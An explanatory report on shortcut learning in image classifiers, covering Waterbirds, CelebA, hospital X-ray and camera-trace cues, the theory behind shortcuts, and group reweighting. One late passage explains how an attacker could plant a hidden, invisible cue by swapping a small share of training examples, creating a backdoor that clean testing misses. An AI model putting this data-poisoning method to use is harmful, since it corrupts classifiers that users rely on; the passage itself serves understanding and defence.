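# Shortcut learning in image classifiers, and resampling training data so that a network relies on a chosen feature

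## What is a shortcut, and what does it mean for a network to rely on a feature?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "landbird" or "waterbird". Instead of writing the rule that connects pictures to labels, its makers collect labelled examples and run a procedure that adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. The resulting program is often accurate on new pictures of the same kind, but sometimes for a reason nobody intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well from that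 hospital's rate of the disease.

Researchers call this shortcut learning. Some remedies discard, repeat or reweight training examples so that the unwanted cue no longer predicts the label. To judge such a remedy, we need to define what it means for a classifier to use a cue.

### Inside an image classifier

A digital picture is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. Most current classifiers are neural networks: they pass this list through a series of layers, and each layer combines the incoming numbers using adjustable values called weights. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, divide the network at its last layer. Everything before that point, the backbone, turns the pixels into a list of internal features. The final layer multiplies each internal feature by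 a weight and adds up the results. With two labels the calculation is

$$s(x) = w \cdot \phi(x) + b$$

where $x$ is the picture, $\phi(x)$ the list of internal features, $w$ the final layer's weights and $b$ a constant. A positive score $s(x)$ gives "waterbird" and a negative score "landbird". The internal features have no names. Nobody sets one aside for beaks and another for water, so a list of their values does not show what the network is using.

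Training sets the weights. For each picture the makers compute a loss, a number that is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. With the usual formula, a probability of 0.9 for the correct label costs about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the weights that make the average loss over all $n$ training pictures as small as possible:

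$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct label of picture $x_i$ and $\ell$ is the loss. The formula has no term for how the network arrives at a label, so training can lead the network to rely on the grass behind a cow if doing so lowers the average loss.

### A rule that works until conditions change

Developers normally test an image classifier on pictures set aside at random from the same collection as the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on such a test but fails when the test pictures differ systematically from the training pictures. A shortcut therefore differs from ordinary overfitting, where the rule fits the training pictures but fails on the ones set aside, and from the intended rule, which keeps working when conditions change.

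In their toy example, the training pictures show stars at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules classify these pictures correctly, using shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A small network trained on them learned the location rule. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when location no longer matched the category. Testing it on any number of pictures with the original layout would not have exposed the problem, because all three rules classify those pictures correctly. A high score on an ordinary test is therefore no evidence that a network isn't using a shortcut.

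The primary feature (called the "core feature" in many papers) is the property that the developers want the network to base its decisions on. A shortcut feature, or "spurious feature", is a property that predicts the label in the training data but does not reliably predict it where the network will be used. In the toy example, shape is the primary feature and location is the shortcut feature.

### Waterbirds and its four groups

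Most research on the subject uses a few standard datasets, and the one used most in this report is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Each image is labeled waterbird (seabirds and waterfowl) or landbird (all other species), and the background is either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background.

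A group is the set of all examples that share one label and one value of the shortcut feature. Waterbirds has four, with these training counts:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule based only on the background, which labels an image "waterbird" whenever the background is water, is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. It is wrong on all 240 images in the other two groups.

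Some papers attach these counts to the wrong groups, so anyone who looks them up should check the labels. The dataset table in Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, lists 3,498 "water birds" on water and 56 "land birds" on water. Both the bird and background labels are reversed, so swapping only the bird names does not correct the table. Sagawa and colleagues, who built the dataset, give the smallest group as 56 waterbirds on land, and the supplement to *ExMap* (2024) prints all four counts correctly. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, and *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) contain the same error as the 2021 table. A researcher who trusts the mislabelled counts will believe that waterbirds make up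 77% of the training set, when the true figure is 23%, and that landbirds on water are the smallest group.

Average accuracy hides what happens in the small groups. Waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the training images, so a network could fail on all of them and lose little more than one point. The standard measure is instead worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the network handles worst:

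$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\ \text{accuracy on group } g$$

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) expresses worst-group accuracy as the highest error rate in any group. The background rule has a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, and it reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test images and 60.0% on the worst group. The test set shows each kind of bird equally often on land and on water, so that it has enough images of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them. The researchers weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set so that the average reflects the training data. The background rule scores 95% on this weighted average, but would score 50% if every test image counted equally.

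The other main example uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the shortcut feature is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In the same experiments, ordinary training reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group.

Worst-group accuracy also depends heavily on how the experimenter tunes the training. For ordinary training on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues report 6.7% when they stopped after one pass through the data, while Idrissi and colleagues report 85.5% when they chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set. A remedy that reaches 85% may therefore be a large improvement or none at all, depending on which baseline it is compared with.

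### Correlation, encoding and reliance

A correlation is a property of a dataset and exists before anyone trains a network on it. In the Waterbirds training set, for example, the background alone gives the right label 95% of the time. A correlation doesn't always provide a usable rule. According to Idrissi and colleagues' counts for CelebA, 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond. Gender changes the odds considerably, but most women and most men are not blond, so the most accurate rule based only on gender is to always answer "not blond", which is right for 85.1% of the images.

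Definitions of a spurious feature vary. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), a study of the large photograph collection ImageNet, calls a correlated feature spurious only if the classifier has learned to use it, and harmful only if the feature alone can trigger the label. For example, the network classifies a photograph of a bird feeder with no bird as a hummingbird.

A network encodes the background if someone can work out the background from the network's internal features, $\phi(x)$. The usual test is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the background from those features. Probes often succeed; in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023), a linear layer could predict both the label and the spurious feature well from the internal features of pretrained networks.

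A network relies on the background to the degree that its output changes when only the background changes and the bird and everything else stay fixed. This reliance can be slight, so that changing the background shifts the score a little but never reverses the label.

A small calculation shows how encoding and reliance come apart. Let $b$ be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let $c$ be +1 for water and −1 for land. Suppose a network has just two internal features, $b + c$ and $b - c$. If the final layer gives them weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the score is

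$$w_1(b + c) + w_2(b - c) = (w_1 + w_2)\,b + (w_1 - w_2)\,c$$

With weights of 1 and 1 the score is $2b$, and the background has no influence. With weights of 3 and −1 the score is $2b + 4c$, and the background determines the result in every case where $b$ and $c$ disagree. The internal features are identical in both networks, and a probe with weights 1 and −1 recovers the background perfectly from either. Glocker and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing of coloured shapes, in which the same two features separate the colours with one set of weights and the shapes with another. They conclude that finding information in the internal features is not sufficient evidence that the final layer uses it. If the information is absent from those features, however, the final layer cannot use it.

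Real networks can also encode a feature equally well but rely on it to different degrees. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, trained many networks to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with the patient's age as the possible shortcut. For some networks, they removed the age difference between patients with and without the condition in the training data; for others, they widened it to about 11 years. They compared networks from which a probe could predict age equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of the patient's age in networks trained on the balanced data, and by about 47% per decade in those trained on the skewed data.

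Kirichenko and colleagues measured reliance more directly by removing the background from Waterbirds images. They trained networks on several versions of the dataset and tested each network twice, on normal images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst group, normal test images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
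| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

With 95% matching, removing the background raises accuracy on the worst group by about 20 points. The network had encoded the bird well enough to classify it, but the background was overriding that information. The researchers also found that the score for an image is close to the sum of a score for the bird alone and a score for the background alone, much as in the calculation above. All these networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, so much of their ability to recognise birds may have come from that earlier training.

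The network in the bottom row saw no land or water during its training on birds, so it could not have learned a correlation between background and label there. Yet it did about as badly on normal images as the network trained with 95% matching. Backgrounds still changed its predictions, perhaps because they were unfamiliar or because earlier training on ImageNet had left associations behind. A low worst-group accuracy therefore does not by itself show that a network learned a shortcut from the dataset at hand. Brown and colleagues found a related case in a classifier of skin conditions. It performed very unequally across ages when detecting acne, but varying how strongly the network encoded age did not systematically change the inequality, so they concluded that the cause did not appear to be a shortcut.

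### Why the primary feature is a human choice

The pictures in a dataset don't determine which feature a network should use. In their stars and moons example, Geirhos and colleagues say that the network could not possibly have inferred the intended rule from the training data, and that which rule is intended is "in the eye of the beholder". If the Waterbirds task were to name the habitat, the background would be the primary feature and the bird would be the shortcut feature, predicting the right answer on the same 4,555 images. Kirichenko and colleagues ran this reversed task, using the same pictures and changing only the labels, and got similar results.

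A rule that uses the bird fits the standard training set better than one that uses the background, because it is right on all 4,795 images and the background rule is wrong on 240. Those 240 images count as errors for the background rule only because people labelled them by the bird. The version with 100% matching leaves them out, so both rules fit perfectly and the data gives no basis for choosing between them.

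People have different reasons for calling a correlation spurious. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found that only 12 defined the problem in causal terms. The most common objection was that the correlation would not generalise to new data (126 papers). Others were that the feature was irrelevant to the task (104), that using it would do harm (80), and that a human would not use it (53). Some papers gave more than one reason. These reasons can conflict. Sex is a harmful basis for many decisions, but breast cancer is more common in women, and Brown and colleagues warn that removing such information may make a clinical system worse.

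Bell and Wang add that researchers who appeal to generalisation rarely specify which new conditions they mean. For Waterbirds, whether a classifier should use the background depends on those conditions. It could reasonably do so in a survey that only photographs birds in their usual habitat, but not if it has to classify birds in zoos, gardens and rescue centres.

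## Why do image classifiers learn shortcuts?

A network trained only on pictures of birds in their usual habitats gets no information about birds in zoos. Training lowers the network's average loss on the pictures it has, and a shortcut feature helps with that if it goes with the label in those pictures and the network can extract it from the pixels. A feature's predictivity is how often it alone gives the right label. Its availability is how easily a network can extract it, apart from how well it predicts. Predictivity can be calculated by counting training pictures with the right annotations, but availability also depends on the network. A network can rely on a highly available feature instead of one that predicts better.

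### How the training data make a shortcut predictive

The chest X-ray classifier that recognised hospitals comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They gathered 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems and trained networks to detect pneumonia. The hospital predicted the label, because 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital were labelled as pneumonia, against 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at Indiana University's network. The researchers thought part of the gap was real, because most Mount Sinai scans came from portable machines used on inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. They attributed another part to labelling, since the Mount Sinai labels counted a scan as positive even if the radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility.

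Zech and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a random scan with pneumonia a higher score than a random scan without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH scans together reached 0.931 on new scans from the same two hospitals, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai scans alone and 0.733 on the NIH scans alone. The pooled figure is higher than both because the network can also gain by ranking scans from the hospital with the higher pneumonia rate above scans from the other. Ranking the pooled scans by their hospital's pneumonia rate alone, without using the images, gives an AUC of 0.861.

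At Indiana, which supplied no training scans, the same network scored 0.815, well below its 0.931 on the pooled test. The pooled test therefore greatly overstated how well the network would perform at a new hospital. This comparison doesn't show that pooling made the network worse there, because networks trained on one hospital alone did no better at Indiana (0.725 and 0.756).

To isolate the cause, the researchers built five training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals.

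| Pneumonia rate in the cohort | AUC, Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai 9.9%, NIH 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| Mount Sinai 9%, NIH 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Mount Sinai 1%, NIH 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| Mount Sinai 0.1%, NIH 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the network scored about as well in Indiana as in its own hospitals. As the rates moved apart, its score in its own hospitals rose above its score in Indiana, and this gap is statistically significant in all four skewed cohorts. The fall in the Indiana score is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia. The 95% intervals overlap, running from 0.552 to 0.730 in the most skewed Mount Sinai cohort and from 0.645 to 0.819 in the balanced one.

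A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, was right on 99.95% of NIH scans and 99.98% of Mount Sinai scans. The metal tokens helped but weren't necessary. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH scans into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per scan were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient scans from its emergency scans without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency scans with inverted brightness, which the researchers noticed only when they inspected the images by hand. Pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1% for inpatient scans and 32.8% for emergency scans, so a network trained on only one hospital's scans can still learn a shortcut.

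### How availability can outweigh predictivity

In hospital scans the two properties come mixed together. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated them by generating artificial data in which they could set each one independently. Every example has a label $y$, either +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers: $z_c$ for the primary feature and $z_s$ for the shortcut feature. Each number follows a bell curve with variance 1, centred at $y\mu_c$ or $y\mu_s$, and within a class the two have covariance $\sigma_{sc}$. Guessing the label from the sign of feature $i$ alone succeeds with probability

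$$\rho_i = \Pr(y = \mathrm{sign}(z_i)), \qquad \mu_i = \sqrt{2}\,\mathrm{erf}^{-1}(2\rho_i - 1)$$

and $\rho_i$ is the feature's predictivity. The second equation, which uses the inverse of the error function, gives the centre needed for a chosen predictivity. A predictivity of 0.9 needs $\mu = 1.28$ and one of 0.85 needs $\mu = 1.04$.

The network never receives $z_c$ and $z_s$ directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

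$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1. The factor $\alpha_i$, which Hermann and colleagues call amplification, sets how large a mark the feature leaves on the input. It has no effect on predictivity, since dividing by $\alpha_i$ gives back the same $z_i$. In a photograph, amplification corresponds to repeating a feature over many pixels or giving it stronger contrast. The second way to change availability is nesting: before adding a feature to the input, the researchers pass it through $\eta_i$ layers of a random network, so that anyone who wants the feature back must undo those layers.

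Some use of the shortcut feature is sensible here, because both features carry information. With predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85 and a covariance of 0.6, the best possible classifier weights them in proportion to $\mu_c - 0.6\mu_s = 0.66$ and $\mu_s - 0.6\mu_c = 0.27$, so it gives the primary feature about two and a half times as much weight. Amplification doesn't change these proportions. Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as the model's reliance on the shortcut feature minus the optimal classifier's reliance on it. They measure reliance by feeding the classifier $n$ = 900 inputs that cover all combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$ evenly:

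$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,i})\right| - \left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,i})\right|\right)$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted class. Neither the main text nor the appendix on this measure gives the numbers that stand for the two classes. A classifier that uses only the shortcut feature puts 450 of the 900 inputs in the positive class. If predictions are 0 or 1, the first sum is 450, the second is 0 and the reliance is 1. If they are −1 or +1, the first sum is 900 and the reliance is 2. The stated range of −1 to +1 fits predictions of 0 and 1. Using −1 and +1 in the formula doubles the values.

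Hermann and colleagues fixed the primary feature's predictivity at 0.9 and trained an eight-layer network on many combinations of shortcut predictivity and amplification. When the two features predicted equally well, the network relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, it relied more on the shortcut feature even when that feature predicted less well. Adding layers increased this bias in a test where the shortcut feature had 64 times the amplification and a predictivity of 0.85. Nonlinear units, which do more than scale and add their inputs, also increased the bias. Networks without them stayed close to the optimal classifier, while a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias. Networks also relied more on a feature they could recover easily than on one nested under more layers.

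The effect also appears in images at ratios much smaller than 32 or 64. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer image network, on images of a circle and a square. The circle's colour was the shortcut feature and the square's colour was the primary feature. The circle covered up to five times as many pixels as the square. When the two colours predicted the label equally well, the network's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's area. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network over-relied on the circle's colour even when it predicted the label less well than the square's. A background usually fills more of a photograph than the object in front of it, so its area alone may make a classifier rely on it more.

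A later experiment tested this on training sets drawn from Waterbirds, varying how well the background predicted the label while holding the bird's predictivity at 0.99. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier with the same information. Making the background less available, by removing patches of it or turning it grey, made the network more accurate on these birds. Enlarging the bird did too, although that result is harder to interpret because a larger bird is also easier to recognise. A network pretrained on ImageNet responded in the same direction, so pretraining did not remove the effect. Because these edits change the background itself, their effects are better evidence of reliance on the background than worst-group accuracy is.

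### What happens during training

These experiments establish that availability matters without explaining how it acts. One theory starts from the neural tangent kernel, a function that measures how much a small training step on one picture moves the network's output for another. For an extremely wide network the kernel stays almost constant throughout training, and the mathematics becomes tractable. It splits the output into separate patterns, called eigenfunctions, each with a number $\lambda_i$, its eigenvalue. With squared error as the loss, the remaining error along pattern $i$ after training time $t$ is

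$$e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$$

times the error at the start, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A pattern with ten times the eigenvalue of another takes a tenth of the time to learn.

Hermann and colleagues used this theory to ask whether a network's output is more sensitive to the more amplified feature. For a linear network they proved that amplification makes no difference. For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero, the difference in sensitivity has the sign of

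$$a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2$$

where $a_i$ is the amplification of feature $i$. What counts is the product $a_i\mu_i$, so extra amplification can make up for lower predictivity. By this rule, a feature with predictivity 0.85 overtakes one with 0.9 as soon as its amplification is 1.24 times as large.

That threshold isn't a reliable prediction for a real network. The proof assumes a very wide network and little spread within each class, and it replaces the true kernel with an approximation. The difference between the features also appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, since the first eight are zero. The theorem gives the direction of the bias but very little information about its size, and it doesn't cover the effect of depth.

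The number of examples matters as well. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied linear networks on data that fall into clusters of unequal size. They showed that the patterns shared by the largest clusters have the largest eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. Those patterns also keep more influence after training has finished. Suppose the centres of the clusters lie at right angles to each other, and cluster $k$ holds a share $\pi_k$ of the data with its centre at distance $m_k$ from zero. Their result then implies that the trained network's output at that centre, where the correct answer has size 1, has size

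$$\frac{\pi_k m_k^2}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k m_k^2}$$

with $\sigma^2$ the average variance within the clusters. Take two clusters at distance 1 with the shares of Waterbirds' largest and smallest groups, 73% and 1.2%. If $\sigma^2$ is 0.1, the outputs are 0.88 and 0.10, and the network has learned the common cluster well and the rare one hardly at all. If $\sigma^2$ is 0.001 they are 0.999 and 0.92, and the difference in size barely matters. Real Waterbirds groups share backgrounds and kinds of bird, so their centres aren't at right angles and the numbers are only an illustration.

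Lim and colleagues' formula describes the linear function with the lowest average squared error, so training longer would not change it. Hermann and colleagues found that amplifying a feature barely biases linear networks toward it, but even a linear network will rely on a shortcut when most of the training data contains it. The two results don't conflict because they concern different causes of shortcut learning.

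A third account concerns the order in which things happen. Once a network classifies most training pictures correctly by the shortcut feature, their loss is low and they exert little further pull on the weights. Pezeshki and colleagues named this gradient starvation in 2021. The size of the effect follows from the usual loss. A picture to which the network gives the correct label with probability $p$ pulls on the score with strength $1 - p$. At the start $p$ is 0.5 for every picture, so each one pulls the network towards the bird with strength 0.5. Suppose the network first learns the background as well as it can, in a dataset where a share $q$ of the backgrounds match. It settles at probability $q$ for the matching pictures and $1 - q$ for the others. The average pull towards the bird is then $2q(1-q)$, and compared with the start it has shrunk to a fraction

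$$\frac{2q(1-q)}{0.5} = 4q(1-q)$$

In Waterbirds, where $q = 0.95$, 19% of the pull towards learning the bird remains after the network has learned the background. Half of that comes from the 5% of pictures whose background doesn't match the bird. If 99% of pictures match, 4% of the pull remains, and if all of them match, none does. The network can still learn the bird from a small pull if training goes on long enough, unless it gets the mismatched pictures right in some other way, such as by memorising them.

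Starvation occurs only if the network learns the shortcut first, and availability helps explain why it does. Hermann and colleagues describe an earlier study, by Hermann and Lampinen (2020), that trained networks on images with two features that predicted the label equally well. The networks mostly came to represent only one, typically the one that a linear classifier could already read most easily from the untrained network. Some networks even relied on a less predictive feature that was linearly related to the label rather than a more predictive one that was nonlinearly related to it.

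Another explanation is that the standard loss keeps rewarding greater confidence after a classifier gets every training picture right, which pushes it towards the widest possible margin between the classes. This can't fully explain shortcut learning, because Hermann and colleagues still found a bias when they trained with squared error, which gives no such reward. Lim and colleagues also report that the preference for shortcuts remained when they controlled the margin.

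### Does the fault lie in learning labels from pictures?

All of these networks are discriminative, meaning they learn the probability of the label given the picture, $p(y \mid x)$, and can ignore any part of the picture that doesn't help predict the label. A generative classifier learns the probability of the picture given the label, $p(x \mid y)$. It classifies a new picture by combining how probable the whole picture is under each label with how common that label is. It can't model only the background, because training also penalises it for modelling the bird badly. If discriminative training causes shortcut learning, changing the objective should reduce it on the same data.

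In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) compared a generative image classifier with ordinarily trained classifiers. The generative classifier is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures of a given class, and it picks the class for which it removes the noise best. The researchers trained every network from scratch and chose settings without using group labels. On Waterbirds, ordinary training reached 88.8% accuracy on data like the training set and 32.2% on the worst group, while the generative classifier reached 96.8% and 79.4%.

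Some of that large difference depends on the baseline. Networks that start from ImageNet weights do much better than 32.2% with ordinary training, reaching 73.8% in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment. On CelebA, the generative classifier reached 69.4% on the worst group, compared with 50.5% for ordinary training, but a discriminative network trained with the two hair-colour labels sampled equally often reached 68.9%. The image models also differ in design and size, with 395 million adjustable values in the diffusion model and 26 million in the smallest discriminative network. Li and colleagues enlarged the discriminative network and saw no improvement, so size is an unlikely explanation, but the difference in design could still matter.

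Li and colleagues removed that difference in a test on text, training the same architecture with a generative and a discriminative objective to recognise toxic comments. The generative objective raised worst-group accuracy from 35.7% to 61.4% but lowered overall accuracy from 91.4% to 79.8%. On the same dataset, they measured how strongly each comment influenced the weight updates. The influence of the majority comments soon vanished in the discriminative network, as expected from gradient starvation, but not in the generative one.

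Li and colleagues' experiments on artificial data show that the discriminative objective contributes to shortcut learning, but that its effect depends on how consistently the primary feature predicts the label. They trained two linear classifiers, one generative and one discriminative, on data with a primary feature that separates the classes perfectly, a shortcut feature that is right 90% of the time, and about a thousand columns of noise. The generative classifier placed almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 examples, whereas the discriminative one needed thousands to stop using it. When the primary feature was made four times as variable, so that it predicted the label less consistently, the generative classifier did worse than the discriminative one on both ordinary and minority examples. Li and colleagues also say that classifying pictures with a generative method currently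 takes an impractical amount of computation.

### Traces of the camera

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for cues that, unlike backgrounds and metal tokens, people can't see. They examined 47 vision encoders, which are backbones trained once on a large collection of images and then reused for many tasks. A linear probe could identify which of six levels of JPEG compression had been applied to an image, often with more than 80% accuracy for encoders trained on pictures with captions. It could also identify the camera's manufacturer. To prevent the probe from relying on the subject of the photograph, the researchers covered 95% of each image. Accuracy among nine manufacturers, where chance is 11%, still exceeded 20% for all the caption-trained encoders and 30% for some.

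These results concern only what the encoders encode. A test on uncovered images gave a first sign that this information also influences the output. Ramos and colleagues used CLIP, an encoder trained on captions, to find the ten images most similar to a given photograph, and 70% came from the same type of camera as the photograph (smartphone or non-smartphone). For one encoder trained on ImageNet labels, 53.1% did.

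*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) examines why image encoders are sensitive to traces of how a photo was taken and saved. People photograph different things with different equipment and settings. In LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web, football pictures tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. In ImageNet, the association between an image's class and its JPEG settings is very weak, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). In the larger version of ImageNet, it is 0.067. Encoders trained on the larger version were more sensitive to these traces, though their training recipes also differed slightly.

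In a controlled experiment, Stojnić and colleagues assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings and recompressed every training picture. They varied the proportion of pictures that received their class's setting instead of a random one, and trained a new network on each version. When compression was independent of class, a probe could barely recover the JPEG setting from the network. Networks trained with a stronger link between setting and class encoded the setting better and relied on it more in their predictions. Accuracy on ordinary test images dropped noticeably once the link was strong, while accuracy on test images with the same link rose. The networks also became better at encoding resizing, aperture and camera manufacturer, which the researchers had not tied to the classes, which suggests that they had learned to attend to fine pixel traces in general.

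To measure reliance on compression, the researchers changed only the JPEG settings of the reference images with which each test image was compared. In one condition, only reference images of the correct class shared the test image's setting, and in the other, only those of the wrong classes did. If compression had no influence, accuracy would be the same in both. For a standard 50-layer network trained on unmodified ImageNet, accuracy differed by 2.7 percentage points, against an overall accuracy of 78.2%, so its reliance on this shortcut was real but small. The compression traces were still highly available, since a probe could read them well after only two of the network's five blocks. The later blocks partly discarded the traces in this network, but not in one trained with a strong link between compression and class.

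Stojnić and colleagues also drew three sets of 6.4 million images from LAION, with a strong, a natural and a weak association between topic and camera settings. They made the weak set by discarding images until each combination of settings had a more even spread of topics. Networks trained on that set were generally less affected by camera settings and best at recognising content, while those trained on the strong set were the most affected and the worst at recognising content. The probe results were less clear, so changing the data can affect what a network relies on without affecting what it encodes as clearly.

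### How few altered examples are enough

The hospital and camera cues got into these datasets unintentionally, but someone who supplies training data could plant such a cue on purpose, without editing any images. Changing Zech and colleagues' balanced cohort into the one with pneumonia rates of 9% at Mount Sinai and 1% at NIH would mean replacing 800 of the 20,000 patients, or 4%. At Mount Sinai, 400 patients with pneumonia would replace 400 healthy ones, and at NIH, 400 healthy patients would replace 400 with pneumonia. The overall rate of the disease would stay the same. The network trained on the balanced cohort scored equally inside and outside its own hospitals, while the one trained on the unbalanced cohort scored 0.860 inside and 0.650 outside.

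Neither that experiment nor the one with JPEG settings looked for the smallest number of altered pictures that works. There may be no fixed minimum, because in Lim and colleagues' formula for linear networks, the influence of a cluster depends on the product $\pi_k m_k^2$, its share of the data times the square of its distance from zero. The influence reaches half its full strength when that product equals $\sigma^2$. If the altered pictures form their own cluster, a mark with $m_k^2$ equal to 100 times $\sigma^2$ reaches half strength with 1% of the data, and a mark with $m_k^2$ equal to 1,000 times $\sigma^2$ needs only 0.1%. An attacker who controls few pictures can therefore compensate with a mark that is easier to extract. The calculation ignores the rest of the marked picture, such as a bird or a lung. If the network can already classify the picture from that, there is less left for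 the mark to explain, and its influence will be weaker.

Stojnić and colleagues' results suggest two further advantages for an attacker. A link that covered every picture in some of the classes seemed to have more effect than one spread thinly over all of them, so an attacker may do better to concentrate on a single class. The network can also extract marks that a person can't see, so checking the pictures by eye may not reveal them.

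Once the classifier is in use, the attacker can add the mark to any picture to push the prediction towards the chosen label. Security researchers call this a backdoor. Testing on clean pictures doesn't reveal it because none of them carry the mark, and a test set taken from the same altered collection may even make the network look better. Group balancing would remove the link between mark and label, but it requires knowing which pictures carry the mark, which the attacker has good reason to hide.

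## How does resampling leave the primary feature as the only useful one?

Developers who know which pictures carry the shortcut feature can break its link with the label without editing any pictures. They change how much each picture counts in training until the shortcut feature is equally common under every label. A rule based on the shortcut alone then does no better than guessing, while the primary feature predicts the label as well as before.

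### Two sets of weights

Let $y$ be the label and $a$ the value of the shortcut feature, so that every pair $(y, a)$ is a group. Let $p(y,a)$ be the group's share of the training pictures, $p(y)$ the share of pictures with that label and $p(a)$ the share with that value of the shortcut. If the label and the shortcut had nothing to do with each other, each group's share would be $p(y)\,p(a)$. Developers can bring this about by multiplying the loss of every picture by

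$$w(y,a) = \frac{p(y)\,p(a)}{p(y,a)}$$

because the group's share then becomes $p(y,a)\,w(y,a) = p(y)\,p(a)$. Kamiran and Calders developed this weighting to remove discrimination from training data without changing any labels. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, read the formula as an expected share divided by an observed one. A group that is rarer than expected gets a weight above 1, and a group that is more common than expected gets a weight below 1. Since their effect is to make label and shortcut independent, "independence weights" is a convenient name for them.

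Independence weights preserve the overall frequency of each label and each shortcut value. Developers who also want all groups to count equally use equal-group weights, which are proportional to $1/p(y,a)$. Both kinds of weights have the form $q(y)\,q(a)/p(y,a)$, where the developers choose the frequencies $q$. Idrissi and colleagues apply equal-group weights by changing the probability of drawing each picture during training instead of multiplying its loss, which has the same effect on average.

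In Waterbirds, 23.2% of the training pictures show waterbirds and 74.1% have a land background. If bird type and background were unrelated, waterbirds on land would make up 17.2% of the set. They make up 1.17%, so their independence weight is 14.7. The table gives all the weights, based on the counts in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), which matches the counts to the correct groups. The equal-group weights are scaled to average 1.

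| Group | Pictures | Independence weight | Weighted count | Equal-group weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.78 | 2,729 | 0.34 | 1,199 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 5.18 | 953 | 6.5 | 1,199 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 14.7 | 825 | 21.4 | 1,199 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.27 | 288 | 1.13 | 1,199 |

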